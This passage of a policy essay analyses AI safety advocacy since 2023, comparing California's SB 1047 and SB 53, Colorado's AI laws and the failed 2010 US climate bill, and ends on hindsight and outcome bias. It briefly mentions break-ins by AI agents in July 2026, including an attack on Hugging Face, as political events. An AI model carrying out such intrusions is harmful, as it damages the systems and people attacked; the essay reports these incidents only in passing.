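3. *Partisan alliances.* European advocates wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models and ended up defending the whole act alongside civil-society groups that industry and the right disliked. When advocates agreed with leading AI companies about testing, critics accused them of helping those companies capture the regulators.
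4. *Organised opponents.* The people who fought California's bill now knew each other and knew which attacks worked, so they would be quicker and more effective next time.

Leicht concluded that two years of campaigning had not obviously made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. He thought advocates should have put more effort into AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models and build expertise. Few companies object when a government founds one, and a respected institute could recommend rules when lawmakers were next open to regulating AI.

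He conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first. He also conceded that if 2023 was the only chance to regulate, advocates were right to put all their effort into it then, and arguably should have asked for more.

The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 support his assumption that smaller accidents would come first. But the early campaigns were still useful, since the FRONTIER Act draws on their results.

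### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 is Leicht's first example of a failure. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them. A developer would have had to

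- write a safety protocol before training began, and be able to shut down the model and every copy it controlled,
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure,
- keep the model off the market if the risk of such harm was unreasonable,
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026,
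- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to check who their customers were. This went well beyond the disclosure duty in Executive Order 14110.

Legislators kept amending the bill, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists versions up to 22 August, six days before the Assembly's final vote. Leicht notes that critics mostly stayed opposed despite substantial concessions. He treats this as a sign of how firmly the bill had set people against safety rules, but it also counts against his argument. If the bill's ambition had caused the opposition, making it less ambitious should have won over some of the critics. They may instead have objected to any binding rule.

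The bill's supporters and opponents did not divide neatly by party or industry. Elon Musk supported it and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticised it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). California Compute's *SB 1047 veto* quotes a letter of support from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and from current and former employees of leading AI companies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley opposed it, according to Matt Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). Leicht admits that this mix makes California a less clear example of partisan alliances.

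### Why did Newsom veto it?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system for something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

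The demand for evidence supports Leicht's first premise. But Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection about small models was probably not decisive, since the law he signed a year later also puts its main duties on the largest developers. California Compute, which supported the bill, argued that his objection would rule out any bill, because none can cover every future risk. Another supporter, thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, rejected regulating uses instead, because nobody could enforce limits on what people do with an unsafe system once it exists.

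### What changed in SB 53?

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, a little over three months after the veto. The governor's working group on frontier AI then published a report that emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote his bill to follow the report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

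Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law, SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 does not require a "kill switch" or third-party audits. BillTrack50 (2025) puts SB 53's maximum civil penalty at $1 million.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
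|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Write it, follow it and publish it |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down every copy it controls | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year | None |
| Risk assessments | Yearly signed statement to the attorney general | Assessments of catastrophic risk shared with the state, plus public transparency reports |
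| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Computing providers | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| New regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost for a first harmful or dangerous violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million |
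| Public computing cluster | State must plan one | State must plan one |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure duties but dropped the duties that could have delayed or prevented a model's release. It also lowered the penalties. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing power for a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first harmful violation of SB 1047, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

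The weaker bill, SB 53, won little more support in the legislature than SB 1047 had. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. After an intervening election, SB 53 got 59 votes in the Assembly (FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025)) and passed the Senate by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)). Most legislators had been willing to pass the stronger bill, so if SB 1047 asked for too much, it was mainly too much for the governor.

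### Did SB 1047 help SB 53 to pass?

Some defenders of ambitious bills argue that a strong first bill makes a weaker second one easier to pass. California is a fairly good example. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom said the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats and promised to work with the legislature on a better approach. Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the three groups that had announced the veto on behalf of SB 1047's supporters, were also among SB 53's official sponsors, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

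Leicht had predicted that the opposition would do better the next time California tried. Opponents did not stop the next bill, though they could reasonably say they had already won by getting rid of the release ban and the audits.

Whether SB 1047 was worth pursuing depends on what advocates could have passed instead. Newsom signed more than a dozen AI bills in the month before the veto, so he might well have signed a disclosure law like SB 53 in 2024. In that case, SB 1047's ambition delayed California's law by about a year. But if nobody would have proposed a frontier bill without SB 1047, it brought the law forward. I find the first possibility somewhat more likely than SB 1047's defenders do, but the veto message and the votes aren't enough to settle the question.

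Federal politics had also changed between the two bills. By September 2025, Trump had revoked Biden's order and the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Newsom had said in 2024 that federal inaction would strengthen the case for a state law, so he might have been more willing to sign even if SB 53 had been stricter.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act tests Leicht's first premise because the law had little to do with speculative dangers. It dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. COHealthCom's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections* traces it to a bipartisan working group of about 30 state lawmakers. If opposition to AI regulation was mainly a reaction to warnings about technology that did not yet exist, this law should have met less of it.

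Asking for too much did not provoke the backlash. A week after Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill, SB24-205, sixteen organisations wrote to him, including trade groups for lenders, advertisers and payment companies. Their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (24 May 2024), complained that the bill had gone through the legislature in less than four weeks. The bill was based on one from Connecticut, and MultiState reports that Colorado's lawmakers passed it a day after a veto threat had effectively killed the Connecticut bill.

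Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that Polis signed the bill "with reservations". Within four weeks, he published a letter with the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promising to revise the law before it took effect (State of Colorado, 2024).

The law was due to take effect in February 2026, more than twenty months after Polis signed it. That gave opponents two legislative sessions to change it before anyone had benefited from it, while companies could already point to the costs they expected. This fits Leicht's second premise well. SB 53, by contrast, took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

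Lawmakers could not agree on a revision in 2025 and postponed the law to 30 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). In October 2025 Polis convened a working group of consumer advocates, hospitals, schools, businesses and investors. CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026) reports that the group unanimously backed a draft replacement, published on 17 March 2026. xAI sued to block the old law three weeks later, so the suit cannot explain the main terms of the compromise.

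The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) reports that the new law removed two of the most burdensome requirements, risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments. But National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) points out that the law is not weaker in every way.

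| | 2024 law | What Colorado's leaders promised in June 2024 | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Investigation by the attorney general after the fact | Both requirements removed |
| Telling consumers | Required | Move away from disclosure in advance | Notice before use, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
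| Appeals | Consumers had a right of appeal | Appeal only to the attorney general or civil rights commission | Review by a person who can overrule the system |
| Small businesses | Partly exempt | Concentrate on developers rather than smaller users of AI | No exemption |

The new law gives consumers more than Polis, the attorney general and Rodriguez had promised businesses in 2024. One likely reason is that the old law was about to take effect, so companies that wanted to get rid of it had to accept something in exchange. If Colorado had passed nothing in 2024, they could have held out for no law at all. The Colorado Hospital Association, which had signed the critical letter in 2024, testified for the replacement, as did the state's technology association and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026).

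As a result, Colorado's AI rules were delayed. The old law never took effect, and the new one is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit holds it up (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In October, Mills reported that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was still suspended (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The compromise remained open to challenge even though the state's own technology association supported it.

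### Would companies have organised anyway?

Narrow bills have also met strong resistance. CAID lists three Colorado bills from 2024 and 2025 against particular uses of pricing algorithms, such as software that helps landlords coordinate rents. All were much narrower than the AI Act, but real estate and software companies opposed them. Two failed in the legislature, and Polis vetoed the third. Minnesota's narrow ban on sexual deepfake tools also drew a lawsuit from xAI. The moratorium that Congress considered in 2025 would have blocked modest state laws along with ambitious ones.

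By contrast, Colorado's three laws against deepfakes cost most companies little and passed with broad support. A bill's cost to organised businesses therefore seems to predict resistance better than its ambition does.

Ambition still matters, because a law that covers more industries attracts more opponents. Hospitals and card companies had reason to oppose Colorado's law but not a law on frontier models. A bill can also frighten people it does not cover. SB 1047's critics included smaller technology companies and academics who favour open-source AI, although few of them would have trained a model costing over $100 million. Clearer drafting or a narrower bill might have kept some of these groups from opposing it.

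### Were safety institutes a better choice?

Leicht's alternative has held up fairly well. The American and British institutes outlasted the reporting requirement in Biden's order, and the British one seems to have influenced Burnham.

But an institute that tests models only with companies' agreement cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. An institute can also survive but stop serving its founders' aims, as the American one did. Leicht wanted advocates to get such institutes protected in law, which in the United States would have required an act of Congress. That was probably easier than passing binding rules for companies, but Congress did neither.

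Advocates have another reason for caution besides backlash. The talk *How to change a changing world* warns that a movement with real political influence can do great harm by getting what it asks for. Its main example is environmentalists who blocked nuclear power and, in the speaker's view, made climate change worse. A badly designed AI law could similarly make it harder for companies to use new safety techniques. Advocates who are unsure which rules would work have more reason to ask first for institutes that can find out.

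### Did advocates raise the alarm too early?

Other critics think advocates had too few allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a small technical community raised the alarm before it had built a coalition that could turn people's anxiety into political action. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most. It also cites a survey of 17 AI safety experts, whose main complaints were that their field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical.

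Alex McCoy, who works on coalitions at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will shape the result. He expects that if safety advocates stay out of ordinary politics, their concerns will be left out. Leicht, by contrast, fears that a popular movement built on issues such as data centres could drop extinction risk from its demands, and that a badly run one could damage the experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation.

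McCoy's advice conflicts with Leicht's third premise, because the allies who bring votes also bring opponents. So far the evidence on influence favours McCoy. Anger about data centres helped put frontier AI bills on the new Congress's agenda, and the bills still include their provisions on catastrophic risk. But they have not passed, and Leicht fears what legislators would drop in the final bargaining.

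Advocates also probably could not have built such a coalition in 2023. Public interest in AI regulation was still very low, and data centres became a national issue only years later. Advocates could have got to know unions and child-safety groups earlier, but few voters were already angry about AI. Waiting for a coalition would have meant saying little in 2023, when governments were unusually willing to listen.

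A lack of allies explains why advocates were weak better than it explains why their opponents organised. Transformer suggests a more direct harm from raising the alarm without giving people a political outlet. It says the Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house in April 2026 may have been a foreseeable result. One attack is very little evidence for that, and the article itself notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect.

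### What would show that advocates caused the backlash?

The most useful evidence would be the timing of lobbying, which lobbying registers record. If SB 1047 provoked the opposition, the number of companies lobbying on AI in California should have jumped after the bill was introduced in February 2024, and by more than in states without a frontier AI bill. If companies were organising anyway because AI was becoming more valuable to them, lobbying should have risen at about the same time everywhere.

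The timing in Colorado suggests that the bill's opponents were already organized, not brought together by a backlash. The industry letter lists objections that groups such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress had sent to legislators in April 2024, within weeks of the bill's introduction.

Opponents' stated reasons also help answer the question, if we separate objections that a smaller bill would have met from those that apply to any bill. The Colorado letter contains both kinds. A slower, narrower bill would have answered its complaints about the rushed process, the attorney general's broad powers and the risk to small companies, but not its arguments that existing discrimination law was enough, that AI policy was a national matter and that Colorado should not act alone. Opponents can exaggerate their reasons, so a better test is whether they stop objecting once they get what they asked for.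 The hospital association stopped objecting, while SB 1047's critics mostly did not.

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI bill and Connecticut considered nearly the same one but did not pass it. Comparing the two states could show whether passing a law provokes more opposition than proposing one, though the comparison is difficult. Both states had new AI laws by 2026, so neither Connecticut's failed bill nor Colorado's unpopular law stopped legislators from trying again. Mills reports that Connecticut's new law began to apply in October and requires employers to say whether AI played a part in layoffs.

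A better comparison would include states where advocates had asked for very little, to see whether AI bills there later met less lobbying and passed more easily. But it could detect only local backlash, because the super PACs, the proposed moratorium and Trump's order against state AI laws were national. Legislators in a state where advocates had asked for almost nothing could still face opposition provoked by demands made in California.

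## What does the failure of US climate legislation in 2010 show?

The climate bill that failed in 2010 shows that an issue can stay in national politics for decades without Congress ever passing the law its advocates first asked for. Congress came close to limiting greenhouse gas emissions in 2009 and gave up a year later. It passed a large climate law of a different kind in 2022, then repealed much of that law in 2025. This history counts against the view that the 2023 surge of AI governance was an anomaly, but it should reassure AI safety advocates only a little, because the next good chance to pass a major climate law came twelve years later, and no Republican voted for the 2022 law.

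### How cap-and-trade works

The bill relied on cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and issues allowances up to that limit (the cap). Each allowance lets its holder emit one tonne, and companies can buy and sell allowances.

Suppose two power companies each emit 100 tonnes, and the government gives each of them 80 allowances. Company A can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and company B for $50. If they could not trade, each would cut 20 tonnes, at a total cost of $1,200. With trading, A cuts 40 tonnes for $400 and sells its 20 spare allowances to B for, say, $30 each. B pays $600 instead of $1,000, and A makes $200 after paying for its cuts. Total emissions fall to 160 tonnes either way, but trading lowers the cost of the cuts from $1,200 to $400.

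Allowances are worth money, so a government can win over an industry by giving them away instead of selling them. Much of the bargaining over the bill was about who would get free allowances.

The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, traces environmentalists' faith in this method to 1990. That year Congress and a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, adopted emissions trading for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. It worked and cost less than expected, and many environmentalists concluded that a market-based limit could win over both companies and Republicans.

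### The rise and fall of the Waxman–Markey bill

The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007. By then, Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had reached cinemas across the country, and a United Nations panel of climate scientists had just published a stark report.

In January 2007, company heads and leaders of large environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to negotiate a climate bill they could all support. The Senate had already voted on cap-and-trade twice, and it voted again in 2008. The bills got 43, 38 and 48 votes, short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Both presidential candidates in 2008 supported cap-and-trade, and the Republican, John McCain, had co-sponsored the first two bills.

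The House bill came from two Democrats, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' scorecard *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, so it would have failed if four of those Republicans had switched. Those Democrats opposed it largely because of concerns about farming and about coal power in the South and Midwest, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House*.

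One attempted compromise after another failed in the Senate. The explosion of a BP oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 made a deal harder to reach, because the proposed terms included benefits for oil states. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up in July without holding a vote, and Republicans won the House that November.

### Skocpol's diagnosis

Skocpol blames the failure partly on USCAP's method, an insider bargain between companies and environmental organisations. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the result. The environmental leaders, however, were relying entirely on a deal, so they kept making concessions.

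Her second criticism is that nobody built a movement to push the bill through. She compares the bill with Obama's health care reform, which passed in March 2010. Health reformers had Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups with partners in dozens of states and a budget of about $47 million. Climate campaigners had more money but spent much of it on advertising that avoided specifics. In May 2009, only 24% of Americans told pollsters they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year, while *Down to the Wire* (Miller, 2009) reported an estimate of $140 to $175.

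Third, Skocpol argues that Republicans had already moved away from supporting environmental measures. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they support such measures. Skocpol found that the gap between the parties' average scores was 24 points in 1970, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Voters were much less divided. From the mid-1990s until 2006, Republican and Democratic voters were only 10 to 15 points apart on whether the country spent too little on protecting the environment.

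Republican voters turned more sceptical from 2007, as Fox News greatly increased its climate coverage and began to present the science as a hoax. Skocpol also cites a statistical study by Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, which found that statements and votes by politicians of the two parties had the largest effect on public concern, while severe weather had no significant effect. Then the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, helped defeat Republicans it considered too willing to compromise. Of 20 serious Republican challengers for Senate seats in 2010, 19 called climate science inconclusive or wrong.

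The evidence about Republicans is the strongest part of her case, but it weakens her claim that the cap-and-trade campaign did much to provoke its opponents. More than three-quarters of the growth in the congressional gap between 1990 and 2010 had happened by 2000, before USCAP existed, so the campaign did not create the division in Congress, though it may have angered conservative voters.

Skocpol's argument about a missing movement rests mainly on a comparison with health reform, but the two bills needed different votes. Health reform could pass with Democrats alone, so a coalition that pressured Democrats was useful. The climate bill needed either Republicans or Democrats from coal states. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013), an economist's reply to her report, cites research showing that conservative representatives from poor, high-carbon districts do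 not vote for carbon regulation. A movement would have had to be strong in those places. The Senate insiders Skocpol interviewed about health reform also dismissed the coalition's role, though they may have had reasons to play it down.

### Recession, health care, the filibuster and lobbying

The recession was probably not enough to sink the climate bill, though it likely made opponents' warnings about cost more persuasive. Many environmentalists blamed the recession, and a Legal Planet economist and a colleague found that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose. But public concern had started to fall in mid-2007, before the recession, and the House passed the bill during the downturn.

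Others said that Obama should have put climate ahead of health care, but the climate bill passed the House months before the health bill did, and the White House helped find the last votes. When campaigners wanted Obama to do more, his chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, reportedly told them "to get me some Republicans". Putting climate first seems unlikely to have won any Republican support.

The filibuster mattered, but the bill might have failed in the Senate even without it. About 17% of the House Democrats who voted opposed the bill. If Senate Democrats had split the same way in early 2010, about 49 of the 59 in their caucus would have supported it, one short of the 50 needed with the vice president's casting vote. Six Republicans had voted for a cap in 2003. Six Republican votes in 2010 would have raised the total to about 55, enough for a simple majority but short of the 60 needed to overcome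 a filibuster. The 60-vote rule and the loss of Republican support together explain the failure better than either does alone.

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. To gauge the effect, Ashwin Rode and a co-author used a prediction market on the bill to see which companies' share prices rose or fell when it looked more likely to pass, as emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains. They estimated that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC, the university's energy policy institute. Companies expected to gain from the bill spent more than those expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. These estimates depend on a model of how lobbying works, but even if they are right, the bill would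 have had only slightly better than an even chance without any lobbying.

### What happened after 2010?

Some states set up carbon markets without Congress. A group of northeastern states already had one for power plants, California opened a broader one, and Washington State followed in 2023. Oregon's House passed a similar bill in 2019, but Republican state senators walked out to deny the Senate the quorum it needed to vote.

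The federal government turned to the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an "endangerment finding" that six of these gases threaten public health, which became the legal basis for limits on vehicles, power plants and the oil and gas industry. The House voted 255 to 172 in April 2011 to take away the EPA's power to set such limits, but the bill died. In 2022 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority over power plants but narrowed it significantly (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump repeals EPA's ability to regulate climate pollution*).

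In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with roughly $370 billion for energy and climate. The act paid companies and households to use clean energy and did not put a general price on carbon. Democrats passed it through a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, and no Republican voted for the bill.

In July 2025, Republicans used the same procedure to pass a bill that ended many of its tax credits, including those for electric cars, home solar panels and, after a transition, most new wind and solar farms. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage mostly survived. The Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the same bill.

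On 12 February 2026 the EPA revoked the endangerment finding. The repeal ended all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks, according to AP's *Trump's EPA revokes scientific finding that underpinned US fight against climate change* (2026), but repealing the rules for power plants and for oil and gas requires separate procedures. A later president could not restore the finding by order alone. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council says in The Independent's *What to know about EPA decision to revoke a scientific finding* that the agency would have to repeat the scientific and legal process, which could take years. Chemnick (2026) reported in August, in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, that the administration's next step might be delayed.

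US emissions fell even though the bill failed. In early 2012, carbon dioxide emissions reached a twenty-year low, mainly because cheap shale gas was replacing coal. By 2020, partly because of the pandemic, US greenhouse gas emissions were about a fifth below their 2005 level, which met the bill's target for that year. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists the shale boom among the changes AI policymakers can learn from. One lesson is that a cheaper and safer technology can reduce a risk when Congress does not. However, gas still pollutes, and a temporary fall in emissions does not stop warming.

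### Which reading does this history support?

In 2011, official attention to climate policy had changed direction more than it had disappeared. The House was still voting on the issue, but now to remove the EPA's powers. The earlier surge in attention would still have looked like an anomaly, because public worry about climate change was below its 2007 peak, the Senate had dropped the climate bill, and the new House majority had closed the committee on global warming that Democrats set up in 2007.

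By 2022 the anomaly reading had failed. Democrats created a new House climate committee in 2019, after regaining the chamber, and then passed the largest climate law in the country's history. This fits the baseline reading, under which a friendlier government resumes the work. The volatile-baseline reading fits a little better, because the new law used subsidies instead of a cap.

The reversals since 2025 also favour the volatile-baseline reading, except on partisanship. The partisan split on climate has hardened, whereas the volatile-baseline reading predicted that the parties would swap positions and the baseline reading predicted that the split would narrow. Federal policy now changes direction when the presidency changes party. None of the three readings describes this combination of lasting attention and fixed party lines. If AI follows the same path, advocates will keep getting new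 chances, but only when one party holds power, and the other will undo part of what they win.

### How close is the comparison with AI?

Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that many parties contribute to both climate change and AI risk, and that governments will have to get all of them to stop. After carbon pricing proved hard to enact, climate policy advanced through a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies and research grants. AI safety policy may have to advance the same way, and the states' varied AI laws already somewhat resemble such a patchwork.

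| | Climate | AI | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry partners | Companies negotiated a bill while their trade associations could fight it | Company leaders asked for rules in 2023, and some later opposed or weakened them | Close |
| Public opinion | Wide concern, but low priority and little understanding of the bill | Wide concern, but mostly about jobs and data centres | Close |
| State action | Carbon markets in some states | Frontier laws in three states | Close |
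| Republican partners | McCain sponsored bills, then abandoned them | Some Republicans sponsor frontier bills, with the party divided | Partial |
| Existing federal powers | The Clean Air Act | No comparable statute | Poor |
| Who would pay | Energy companies and nearly every household | Mostly a few frontier developers | Poor |

The difference in federal powers helps explain why AI policy collapsed faster than climate policy. Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months, while the endangerment finding lasted more than sixteen years, including Trump's whole first term, because it rested on a statute and a Supreme Court ruling. AI safety advocates have no comparable legal basis for federal action if Congress stalls again.

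Frontier AI laws have an advantage over climate legislation because they affect fewer companies. A carbon price reaches everyone who buys electricity or petrol, and it took a bill of more than 1,200 pages to satisfy the affected industries and regions. A frontier AI law can be far shorter and need not raise anyone's household bills. But Rode's findings suggest that companies which expect to lose from a law lobby more effectively than those which expect to gain. Clean energy firms stood to make money from a carbon cap, while a frontier AI law creates few obvious winners beyond auditors.

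Visible incidents may help AI regulation more than they helped climate regulation, because an AI break-in has an identifiable company behind it and a heatwave does not. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* says that even a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos remains "a story, not a 'real' event" to most people. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was real, although few voters felt its effects. An incident with a clear culprit can also hurt legislation. The BP spill was enormous, televised and easy to blame on one company, but it hurt the climate bill because the compromise then under negotiation favoured oil states.

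The parties are also less divided over AI than they were over climate in 2009, but that could change quickly. McCain went from sponsoring climate legislation to opposing it within a few years. Members of Congress split over climate long before their voters did, so polls showing that Republicans and Democrats worry equally about AI are weak evidence of how their representatives will vote. A better early sign would be whether Republicans who sponsor frontier AI bills face primary challengers who attack them for it.

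Writers who compare the two issues disagree about Skocpol's remedy, a broad coalition with local branches and a policy that offers ordinary people something concrete. She liked a 2009 bill that would have charged for carbon and sent much of the money to citizens, but AI safety has no obvious counterpart to that payment. Transformer nevertheless calls for a broader base, while Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that movements judge themselves by specific demands, so changing course feels like betrayal. Health Care for America Now is a counterexample, because it dropped its demand for a government-run insurance option in the last weeks and kept pushing for the health-care bill. But it was a coalition of existing organisations with paid staff and agreed principles, which suggests that AI safety advocates should recruit such organisations before trying to start a mass movement.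 *What AI governance can learn from climate* similarly recommends working through political networks that climate groups and others have already built.

USCAP's experience is also relevant to how close advocates should be to the industry. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* asks why people who fear AI do not push harder for regulation, or at least disapprove when friends take jobs making AI more capable. Friendly relations can give advocates information and influence, but they weaken advocates' negotiating position if, like USCAP's environmental leaders, they have too much to lose by walking away.

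### Could AI safety wait twelve years?

A twelve-year delay in AI legislation, counted from 2023, would last until 2035. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, warns that some AI risks may develop much faster than climate change, leaving less time to learn from mistakes. Climate damage builds up with emissions, so delay does harm but later cuts still help, whereas a law to prevent an AI catastrophe would be useless if it passed after the catastrophe.

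The risk added by delaying a law depends on the yearly chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 1% and a good law would halve it (both numbers are invented). Over twelve years the total risk is about 11.4% without the law and 5.8% with it, so waiting adds about 5.5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, waiting adds only 0.6 points. If the danger is low now but grows as AI systems improve, a law passed after six years would still prevent most of the harm that an immediate law would have.

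Fast progress in AI may also shorten the wait for another attempt at legislation. Congress had a bipartisan bill on frontier AI within three years of the 2023 surge, whereas Skocpol, writing in 2013, did not expect another serious push for a carbon cap until after 2016.

The last Senate negotiations in 2010 show that impatience to pass a law can also do harm. To win votes, the negotiators were willing to give up the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. Had they succeeded, the country would have gained a weak cap on emissions but lost the authority on which most federal climate regulation rested for the next decade. The original FRONTIER Act offered a similar exchange, federal duties for AI developers in return for limits on the states. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends partly on what the states would do with their powers if Congress passed nothing until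 2035.

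## Should the 2023 strategy be judged by its results?

Results alone don't show whether the 2023 strategy was good, because a good decision can turn out badly. Advocates had to act before they knew who would win the 2024 election or what Congress would do. A bad result counts against a decision if people could have foreseen it and had a better option, or if similar decisions keep failing for the same reason. By that standard, backing Executive Order 14110 was sound even though Trump revoked it, but relying on AI companies' promises was a mistake.

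### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He told one group nothing more. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened, so most of these students were misinformed. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

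Students who had not been told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points, and the odds they gave the outcome roughly doubled. Being told an outcome also changed which facts students considered important. Those told of a British victory thought it mattered a lot that British officers had learned caution after early defeats, while those told of a Gurkha victory thought it mattered much less.

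Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed the answers of others who did not know the outcome and overestimated them by 8.7 points. Anyone who asks in 2026 what advocates should have expected in 2023 faces much the same task.

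Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found a clear effect among 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when all the comparisons were pooled. A database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its description is so similar to that of Seda and colleagues' study that the two may be the same.

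*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of other experiments and in real-world settings. Warning people about it has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it.

### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is a different error, in which a person who knows exactly what the odds were can still rate a decision higher because it happened to work. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested this by telling American students everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds.

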